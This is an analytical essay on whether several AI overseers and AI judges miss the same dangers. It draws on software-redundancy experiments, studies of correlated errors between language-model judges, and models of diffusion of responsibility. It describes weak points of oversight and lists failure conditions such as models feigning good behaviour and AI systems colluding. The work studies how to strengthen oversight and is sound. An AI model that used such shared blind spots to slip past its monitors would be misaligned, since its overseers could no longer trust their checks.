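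The effective number measures the information in an average of votes, so two groups of overseers with the same effective number can have very different chances of all missing a dangerous model. Suppose instead that every overseer misses the same 6.6% of dangerous models, and that each independently misses 3.6% of the rest. Each overseer still misses 10% overall and the correlation is still 0.64, so the effective number is unchanged. But all ten overseers now miss 6.6% of dangerous models, rather than 1.4%, and adding more overseers will never reduce that figure.

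Eckhardt and Lee doubted for this reason that any single correlation could describe how programs fail together. Littlewood similarly doubted the common engineering shortcut of treating shared failures as a fixed proportion of all failures. Improving each component might mostly remove the faults unique to it, so shared faults would make up a larger proportion of those left. An effective number calculated from everyday mistakes could then be far too high for serious ones.

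### Twenty-seven programmers

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

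A program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Each program was given a different set, because testing them all on the same cases might have removed the same faults from each. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all involved programs from both universities, so the university made little difference. The student with the most experience of this kind of software wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

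Some of the shared faults were subtle mistakes in geometry. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form. More than one student remembered that the angle might be zero but forgot that it might be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases too. The students later gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest, as we would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

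The experiment was controversial among supporters of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating its findings. The original paper noted that the result might not extend to other programs and that N-version programming could still be useful.

The same data give some support to the method. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that groups of three programs, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But the groups varied widely, and some were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A country has only one set of overseers, so a good average across possible sets doesn't ensure that its own set is reliable.

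### Programs written by AI

Hiring separate teams of programmers is expensive, but AI can now write dozens of versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment in June with 23 AI models, each writing the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to a million random cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

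Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The fall in the average is less impressive than it looks, because one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting protects well against such an outlier because the other two programs can overrule it.

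Voting helps much less when programs share a mistake. The worst 5% of single programs failed at least 429 times, and the worst 5% of groups failed 419 times. The published figures are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 cases. If so, a group of three fails on those cases whenever at least two of its members are among the 18. A randomly picked group has a 31% chance of failing this way, compared with 37.5% for a single program.

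The AI programs differed in language, model and the coding tool that ran the model, but many of these differences were superficial. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, leaving out any pair with a program that never failed. In 81 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Pairs produced with different coding tools showed much the same pattern.

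In a larger study that followed in July, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming problems to twelve large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers used five programming languages and three styles of instruction, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Majority voting among three programs raised average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, from 88% to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

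Using different models helped most. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only 27% of the possible gain with three programs and 24% with five. The best pair of models achieved 59% and 69% with the same numbers of programs. Telling a model to find an unconventional solution made almost no difference. No combination beat the best single model, which was right 98% of the time on its own, so adding weaker voters to a strong one did not improve accuracy.

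Nogueira and colleagues calculated the gain expected if the programs failed independently by assuming that every test was equally hard. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, rather than a particular similarity between the models. The cause hardly matters to someone who relies on the vote, since the programs fail together either way. The researchers also left out the largest frontier models and any problem that most programs found very easy or very hard, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

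The programs failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest values a problem allows. This is discouraging for AI oversight, which is mostly concerned with unusual and extreme behaviour. On the other hand, the stronger models failed in ways less similar to other models, so improving each overseer need not make all their mistakes alike.

### Was the specification to blame?

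A badly written specification can cause shared mistakes, because separate teams may all choose the same wrong reading of an ambiguous instruction. Knight and Leveson did not think this had happened in their experiment, because an earlier project had removed many ambiguities from the specification. Ron and colleagues did find an ambiguity in theirs. It did not specify how to measure certain angles, and in borderline cases the two readings gave different answers. They trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis of the faults points mainly to a mistake in geometry. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

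Nogueira and colleagues used programming contest problems, which had precise specifications and a single correct answer. The programs still failed together, so clearer instructions would remove only some of the shared mistakes. The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on a grid's dimensions and ignoring how its values were arranged. Two overseers whose reports list different problems may likewise have overlooked the same thing.

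For overseers, the specification is the law, safety policy or list of dangers that tells them what to look for. Having separate staff doesn't protect against a danger that it leaves out. Knight and Leveson made a related complaint about an earlier experiment, which used three specifications in different specification languages, all written by the same person.

### What institutions do differently

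Two overseers could do worse together than Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts. The formula allows for some models being harder to assess than others, but it assumes that whether one overseer misses a particular model doesn't affect the chance that the other does. That assumption fails if both run the same tests, see only what the developer shows them, or use the same AI model as a judge. A flaw in what they share can make both miss a model that either would have caught with its own methods.

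Two overseers could also do better than two finished programs, because one can read what the other has tested and look somewhere else. Strict separation would give up the benefits of communication. Littlewood and colleagues note that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 partly because it would have restricted contact between software and systems engineers, who catch errors in the requirements by talking to each other. But communication can also make overseers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may reduce the differences between them.

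The experiments also used random test cases, whereas developers do not release models at random. A company learns what its overseers usually catch and fixes those problems first. This improves safety, but a greater share of the remaining dangers will be hard to catch. If hard cases rose from a tenth to half of all dangerous models in the invented example, one overseer would miss 42% of the dangerous models and two would still miss 34%. The overseers' past record would then greatly overstate how well they catch dangerous models.

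Overseers have nothing like the reference program that let the software experiments detect when every program was wrong. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even software engineers cannot show by experiment that programs fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare. Tests with deliberately hidden flaws, modeled on Bunn's mock attacks, would give AI overseers some data on how often they miss the same things, but these tests can include only flaws that somebody has already thought of.

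## Do AI judges share blind spots?

The experiments with AI-written programs tested models as authors, but models now also do much of the checking. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes one language model checking another as a default tool of AI oversight. Models grade test answers, supply the scores that developers use in training and monitor deployed models, all far more cheaply than people could. But if a company's safety team, an outside evaluator and a regulator all rely on AI judges, all three may be getting much the same opinion.

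AI judges could share blind spots even if the organisations using them are unconnected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an engineering standard that counts a checker as independent if its methods, management and funding are separate from the developer's. Two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, or use different models trained on the same public data. Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence for each pair of builder and checker, by comparing how often the checker misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If it misses the builder's flaws more often, the two share weaknesses. The paper is about software security, and the claim that AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together is still a hypothesis. But other researchers have measured how often AI judges make errors together.

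### Nine judges, about two votes

In May, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies that someone is making music but leaves open whether the man is famous. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

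On the main dataset, individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gives the nine judges an effective number of about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time. If the judges had the same error rates but their errors were independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected under independence. An overseer who treated a unanimous panel as practically certain to be right would be badly overconfident.

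The 51 items matter most when any one judge can flag a problem, and by this measure the panel looks somewhat better. The average judge erred on 32% of items and all nine erred together on 5%, roughly the rate expected from two or three independent judges.

Five judges were worth 2.0 independent votes on average, and adding the other four raised that only to 2.2. Using just the best judge from each of the seven families didn't help, as those were worth 1.9. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. The judges were also worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes on the other two inference datasets and when picking the better of two answers.

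People seem to do better, with effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the three inference datasets, but these figures come from simulated panels. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the distribution of the hundred that people had given. If 70 people had chosen "contradiction", each simulated voter had a 70% chance of choosing it. This favours people because it ignores any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The comparison also favours them because the correct answer is defined as the one that most people chose.

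That definition also makes some of the AI judges' errors debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli also calculated that only 7% of the 22-point gap in accuracy came from some items being harder than others. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would not detect items that are easy for people but hard for AI models.

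### Can a panel beat its best judge?

In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel every time. On one dataset it was right 84% of the time and the panel 78%. On the main dataset, removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

These results seem to favour one good judge over a panel, but finding the best judge requires a set of correct answers, which an overseer looking for unfamiliar dangers may not have. Without those answers, it is fairer to compare the panel with the average judge, which was right about 68% of the time on the main dataset, four percentage points less than the panel. Kohli notes that Pat Verga and colleagues made this comparison when they reported in 2024 that panels of smaller, varied models did well.

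In *SynthAVE* (July 2026), Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon reported on a panel that did beat its best member. Its AI judges checked whether product descriptions supported particular facts, such as a laptop stand's colour. The panel used seven models from different families, each with three versions of the instructions, making 21 configurations. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation averaged 0.53 between configurations from the same family and 0.34 across families.

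The panel was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for its best member. Using different models helped more than using different instructions. Three judges from different model families, all with the same instructions, were right 91.8% of the time on average, while one model with three sets of instructions was right 89.9% of the time.

The panel's lead over its best member is less certain than it looks. Another AI system generated the product data and a label for each product. When the panel's majority agreed with that label, as it did for 88.9% of products, the researchers accepted the label as correct without human review. The panel was therefore always scored as right on those products, and any judge that disagreed with it was scored as wrong, even if the label was mistaken. An expert later checked 400 of these labels and overturned 3%. Scarinci and colleagues estimate from this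 audit that about 2% of all the accepted labels are wrong. Correcting those errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%, and might raise the best judge's if it had dissented on the mislabeled products.

The audit also gives some reason to trust unanimous panels. The expert found no errors in 100 cases where all 21 configurations agreed, a much better record than in Kohli's tests. But many questions about a model's safety lack the clear answers that questions about product facts usually have.

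### Judges that resemble the model they judge

A judge can also share blind spots with the model it is examining, which matters even with only one judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which showed how accurate each one was and how far its mistakes overlapped with each judge's.

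In one study, AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Similarity and marks were still correlated after controlling for accuracy, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. An evaluator therefore can't remove this bias just by choosing a judge from another company.

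A simple explanation is that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Using one model's answers to mark the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. This is a problem for an overseer whose judge is weaker than the model being tested.

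Company names are an unreliable guide to which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

Both papers also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues saw this trend across 130 models and found that question difficulty explained little of it. Neither paper establishes the cause. Some of the similarity may come from errors in the answer key, which make every model that knows the right answer look wrong in the same way. If the trend is real, though, AI judges will become less useful as checks on one another as people rely on them more.

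### Do newer models fail together?

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models in June, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models answered questions rather than judging other models' answers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. The true rate is uncertain with so few cases, but the gap suggests that an effective number of independent models calculated from pairs can make a large group look safer than it is. Combining models rarely did better than using the best one, but when quality was equal, groups of different models did better than repeated attempts by one model.

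Gorbett and colleagues examined judges more directly in November, using 15 models that anyone can download. Each model had to decide whether simple claims were true, and the researchers counted "false agreements", where two models accepted the same false claim. As well as reading the models' answers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's internal activity for signs of whether a claim was true. If two readers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

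p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because the mixed pairs happened to include some less accurate models. Even after correcting for this, mixing families reduced false agreement by less than one percentage point.

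Under the formula, making judges slightly more accurate can help more than making their errors less correlated. Suppose that two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and using judges that each accept 17% would reduce it to 8.0%. An overseer that switches to a less accurate judge for the sake of variety could easily end up worse off.

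A second reader was still useful. On average, it disagreed with the more accurate probe on about 40% of that probe's errors, and a person could then have investigated those cases.

### What agreement hides

Many systems that use several AI judges send only the disputed cases to a person. This saves work but misses errors that all the judges share. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared three models that labelled students' mistakes in 100 tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.77 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that agreement among a model's repeated answers was a weak sign of correctness, and was least useful for the most consistent frontier model.

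Judges may also agree because they have all received the same incomplete evidence. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search 15,600 annual reports by American companies for limits set by lenders, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four received the same instructions and the same passages, which keyword rules had selected and which typically made up about 12% of a report. Other AI models then read a sample of the reports in full and found a limit in about one in twenty of those where all four models had found none. Gun traced all 16 shared misses in the main sample to rules that the four models had in common, such as which text they read and which clauses they were told to record. The full-text readers were also AI models and may have missed other limits.

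In another test, Gun changed only whether the search counted loan contracts attached to the reports. Counting them raised the share of reports that each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but changed disagreement between the models by no more than 0.3. Someone checking only for disagreement would hardly have noticed how much the narrower search missed. AI overseers face the same risk if they all read a developer's selection of transcripts or use the same grading instructions. Requesting a different selection of transcripts might help, but adding a different judge would not.

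Gorbett and colleagues find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask each judge separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two judges accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the four datasets, the method gave lower bounds of 2% to 11% for the share of jointly accepted claims that were false. The actual share was 8% to 37%. The method misses shared errors when both judges reject the true claim and accept the false one, because their answers are consistent.

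### Judging safety

Most of these tests used language inference, preference judgements, exam questions or business data, and few involved safety findings. Safety research offers more evidence on how accurate AI judges are than on whether they make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well AI judges recognise successful attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Measured against 6,442 human-verified samples, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. They overstated how often the attacks succeeded, so false alarms were a serious problem, at least in this setting.

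*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges often gave conflicting verdicts on the same material, and that how much they disagreed varied with the safety criterion. They were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit content such as violence. Their disagreements could alert a human reviewer to a problem, but a panel that simply takes a majority vote would discard that information.

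*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) identifies one bias that AI judges seem to share. Their ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's answers to questions about itself, whereas people's ratings of the same behaviour did not. Pooling several judges doesn't remove a bias they all have. If this one extends to safety tests, a whole panel of AI judges could overrate a model that describes itself as careful.

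### Alignment techniques with the same weak points

Shared weaknesses may also arise from how developers train models to behave safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares each of seven alignment techniques with each of seven conditions that might make it fail. The analysis is theoretical and includes no experiments.

Three of the techniques train a model on judgements of its work. In human feedback, people compare the model's answers. In AI feedback, another model compares them, and in weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal for systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides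 hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger one on the combined results.

| Condition | Techniques that it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
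| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The table leaves out three combinations that Dung and Mai marked as unclear. Their written discussion is more pessimistic than their summary in places. For example, they treat very high capabilities there as a threat to Scientist AI, and deception as a threat to iterated amplification.

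Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, the three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods, share almost all their weak points. Using all three would therefore provide much less protection than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because they share only the last condition. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, although nobody has shown that debate works in a frontier model.

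The list of conditions is not exhaustive, and a yes-or-no table can't show how likely each condition is or how often two techniques would fail together. But the analysis raises a further concern about AI judges. Many language models, including those used as judges, are trained with human feedback. If that training can teach a model to feign good behaviour, a judge from a different company may have the same fault as the model it checks.

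## When does sharing a duty make each overseer do less?

A second overseer helps only if sharing the work does not make both much less careful. If one overseer catches 90% of dangers alone, but each catches only about 68% when there are two, the pair catches no more than the one did alone, even if their misses are independent.

When overseers tend to make the same mistakes, each can do only slightly less before they catch fewer dangers together than the original overseer did alone. If the correlation between their misses is 0.3, two overseers must each catch 78% of dangers to match the original one. If it is 0.64, as in the invented example of overseers who find the same models hard to assess, they must each catch 86%. The required rate also depends on the decision rule. Three independent overseers must each catch 54% if any one of them can stop a release, but 80% if stopping it takes a majority.

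Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when each party does less because others share the same duty. Sagan's "social shirking" among nuclear guards is an example. How much less an overseer does depends on what it stands to gain or lose by working hard.

### The price of vigilance

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, analysed a team whose members independently look for an error in a system. If nobody finds it, the system crashes and every member suffers a punishment. Each member *i* chooses a miss rate, *mᵢ*, to make the following sum as small as possible:

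*q* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *mₙ* × *B* + *c*(*mᵢ*).

Here *q* is the chance that there is an error, *B* is the punishment and *c*(*mᵢ*) is the effort needed to achieve the miss rate *mᵢ*. The more colleagues a member has, the less likely the member's own vigilance is to make the difference. Cheng proved that in this model every new member makes all the others less careful.

The team as a whole may still improve, but Cheng found that the chance of a crash falls only if the marginal cost of vigilance rises steeply enough as the miss rate falls. The elasticity must be greater than 1, which means that each halving of the miss rate must cost more than the last. The table applies the model to overseers who would each miss 10% of dangers if they worked alone.

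| Overseers | Each misses, if every halving costs the same | All miss | Each misses, if every halving costs twice the last | All miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 22% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 46% | 10% | 32% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 56% | 10% | 40% | 2.5% |

If each halving of an overseer's chance of missing a danger costs the same, the overseers divide one overseer's effort among themselves, and the public gains nothing. If each halving costs twice as much as the one before, adding a second overseer removes about half of the misses, even though each overseer is less careful than one working alone. The second case seems closer to AI evaluation, where a few quick tests reveal obvious dangers and subtle ones can take skilled people weeks to find. But an evaluator that has already paid for secure access and testing software may find further tests cheap. If each halving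 costs less than the last, adding overseers causes more dangers to be missed.

Cheng also assumed that every member suffers the full punishment. Sharing blame can do more damage than sharing work. If two overseers each face half the punishment, they miss 20% of dangers in the first case and 7.4% in the second.

### Overseers with different aims

Unlike Cheng's overseers, who all want the same thing, those in Ting's game model, in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, can disagree. A "principal", such as a legislature, first decides how many agencies will handle a task. The agencies, whose policy views may oppose the principal's, then choose which policy to pursue or how hard to work. The principal has to anticipate those choices when it sets the number of agencies.

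Ting found that redundancy can help a principal whose agencies want something different, but helps less if even one agency's preferences are fairly close to the principal's. Free-riding can then make several agencies less effective than one. In *Designing Agencies*, a survey of research on how legislatures structure the bureaucracy, Gersen (2011) likewise writes that extra agencies bring policy closer to the principal's wishes when the agencies' preferences are far from the principal's, but produce worse results when they are close.

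The problem arises when agencies care about the same result, because each benefits no matter who achieves it and so can leave the work to the other. Two evaluators that are both sincerely worried about dangerous AI might do this without bad faith, each moving its staff to a different problem because its counterpart seems to be handling this one. That could be a sensible use of scarce experts, provided that each knows what the other has tested. According to Ting's results, a government gains less from adding a second regulator when its first is committed than when its first is too close to the industry.

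Ting also found that a principal may not need redundancy if it can take away an agency's jurisdiction. Gersen describes the threat of losing jurisdiction as a way to make redundant agencies compete. The two points are compatible, since a credible threat can discipline a lone agency and can also make two agencies compete. But Gersen notes that politicians often see only the joint success or failure of several agencies, which makes it hard to know which one to punish.

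Some evidence suggests that real regulators respond to who bears the consequences. *Policy devolution and cooperation dilemmas* (2026) examined inspections of about 6,400 major sources of water pollution in the United States between 2001 and 2014. Regional offices of state agencies do most of these inspections, and their borders usually cut across river basins, so pollution that one office fails to stop may flow into another's territory. Upstream offices tended to inspect more when they controlled more of a basin, while for downstream offices, controlling more of a basin made no difference or was associated with fewer inspections.

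Greater control over the basin went with roughly 0.5 to 2 more inspections per facility per year for facilities well inside an office's territory, but not for those near a downstream border. These are associations, and one of the upstream estimates was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The offices also inspected different facilities, so the study is better evidence that regulators neglect harm outside their territory than that they rely on other regulators to catch it.

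### What bystanders do

The classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility studied strangers rather than officials. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students overheard what sounded like another participant having an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, and others believed that one or four unseen people could hear it too. Students who thought others were listening felt less personally responsible and were slower to report the emergency. According to the psychology page *bystander apathy*, 85% responded when they thought they were the only witness, and 31% when they thought there were four others.

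For oversight, the victim's chance of getting help matters more than the individual failure this result is usually used to illustrate. If five real witnesses had each responded 31% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one responded would have been 84%, almost the same as with a single witness. The four extra witnesses would have neither helped nor hurt, much as in the first case of Cheng's model. This is only a calculation, because each student in the experiment decided alone, and people in a real crowd also take cues from one another's inaction.

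Later work has generally confirmed the effect but found limits to it. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* cites Fischer and colleagues' review of 105 studies in support of the effect. It also describes research in which football fans were more likely to help an injured stranger who was wearing their own club's shirt. A shared identity can thus make people more willing to help, whereas in Ting's model shared aims encourage free-riding. This may be because the fan feels a bond with the victim, while Ting's agencies share an aim with one another.

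The effect also depends on the task and on who else is present. In *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people were less likely to say they would call the police or help the victim if there were other bystanders, but just as likely to say they would confront the harasser or ask others for help. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to act when they could see someone competent nearby. A small evaluator might defer in the same way to a government institute with more staff and better access, even if the institute is examining something else. Both studies measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do in an emergency.

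Bystanders are a poor model for overseers in other respects. They have no assigned duty, have only seconds to decide, and usually remain anonymous, whereas an overseer has an assigned task and puts its name on a report. Nurses who check medicines are a closer comparison, because hospitals assign them the duty and record whether they did it.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, especially if the patient is a child. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and asking whether five millilitres looks right. Both nurses sign the chart after either kind of check.

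Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, sent observers to nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. The observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and noted how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared it with the patient's records to find errors.

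Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses gave 92.5% of these a primed check, 6.5% an incomplete check or none, and only 1% (36 doses) an independent check. An inspector who counted signatures would have found high compliance, because signatures don't show whether a check was independent.

| | Odds of an error with a double-check, relative to without | 95% confidence interval |
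|---|---|---|
| Check required | 0.89 | 0.65 to 1.21 |
| Check optional | 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.95 |

Where policy required a double-check, it made no clear difference to the number of errors or how serious they were. The checks could still have helped, since the interval extends from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. But they took a lot of time, averaging 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

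When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for 416 of 1,577 doses, and those doses had fewer and less serious errors. Perhaps people check more carefully when they decide for themselves that a dose needs it. Alternatively, the nurses who asked for a second check may have been more careful to begin with, or had more time. An observational study can't easily separate these explanations.

We also can't tell from this whether the second nurse was lazy. A nurse who tries hard but starts from a colleague's answer may repeat the colleague's mistake because the check isn't independent. Greater penalties might make a careless nurse work harder, but an independent check requires doing the calculation before seeing the colleague's answer. An AI evaluator that begins by reading the developer's own conclusions about a model has much the same problem.

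Westbrook and colleagues had only 36 independent checks to analyze, too few to measure how well such checks work. Other research doesn't settle the question. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of missed doses, but it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review did not define independent checking or did not examine whether staff did it.

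Some of the neglect has causes other than shared responsibility. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on why nurses skip these checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Diffusion of responsibility would explain only the last. An overseer that appears to be leaving work to others may simply have too few staff.

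In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with deliberate errors, staff found or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards, so they could evidently spot many problems. But when asked to double-check a colleague's work, they completed a median of only one of the seven proper steps, mostly checking just the dose. Doctors were better at noticing recorded allergies, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. A doctor and a nurse might therefore make a better pair than two of either, if both do the check.

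### Making everyone responsible

One response to diffusion of responsibility is to arrange decisions so that nobody can truthfully blame someone else. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) formalizes this idea. It defines an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. An arrangement has "peer *k*-oversight" if every possible harmful outcome has at least *k* responsible agents.

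Their main example has six factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of waste into one of the two lakes it can reach. Four factories can reach each lake, and the fish in a lake die only if all four use it. If one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either can protect all the fish by sending one load to each lake, because the other can then add at most two loads to any lake. If fish die anyway, both agents could have prevented it, so the arrangement has two-oversight. It also protects the fish if one agent goes rogue.

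Mohsen and Naumov proved that if *k*-oversight is possible under some division of control, it is possible with exactly *k* agents. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. A designer who wants two overseers to be responsible for every disaster therefore never needs a third for that purpose. But the theorem is only about who could have prevented the harm, and a third overseer might still notice something the other two missed.

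Whether each overseer is responsible for a bad release depends heavily on the decision rule. If each of two overseers can stop a release, both are responsible when a dangerous model gets out. If three overseers decide by majority and all vote for release, none of them is responsible, because changing any one vote would not have stopped it. Mohsen and Naumov make this point with three agents who vote to kill a cat. They acknowledge that most people would still hold all three responsible, and discuss other definitions that might capture this intuition.

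One alternative is to blame only the agent who removed the last chance of a safe outcome. When agents act in turn, at most one can have done this, so two-oversight is impossible. An organisation that blames whoever signed last uses something like this definition, and gives earlier reviewers a reason to be less careful.

Formal responsibility does not by itself prevent neglect. In Mohsen and Naumov's model, effort is no burden, and an agent counts as responsible simply because it could have acted safely. An overseer with a veto can prevent a dangerous release by refusing every release, so it is responsible even if it had no realistic way to know that a given model was dangerous. Cheng's team members each had the power to find the error and each faced the full punishment, but they still did less as the team grew. In a hospital, too, either nurse can normally refuse to give a dose. Peer oversight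 removes one excuse for neglect and may make penalties easier to justify, but someone still has to discover the missed error and impose the penalty.

### Rivals and the fear of being shown up

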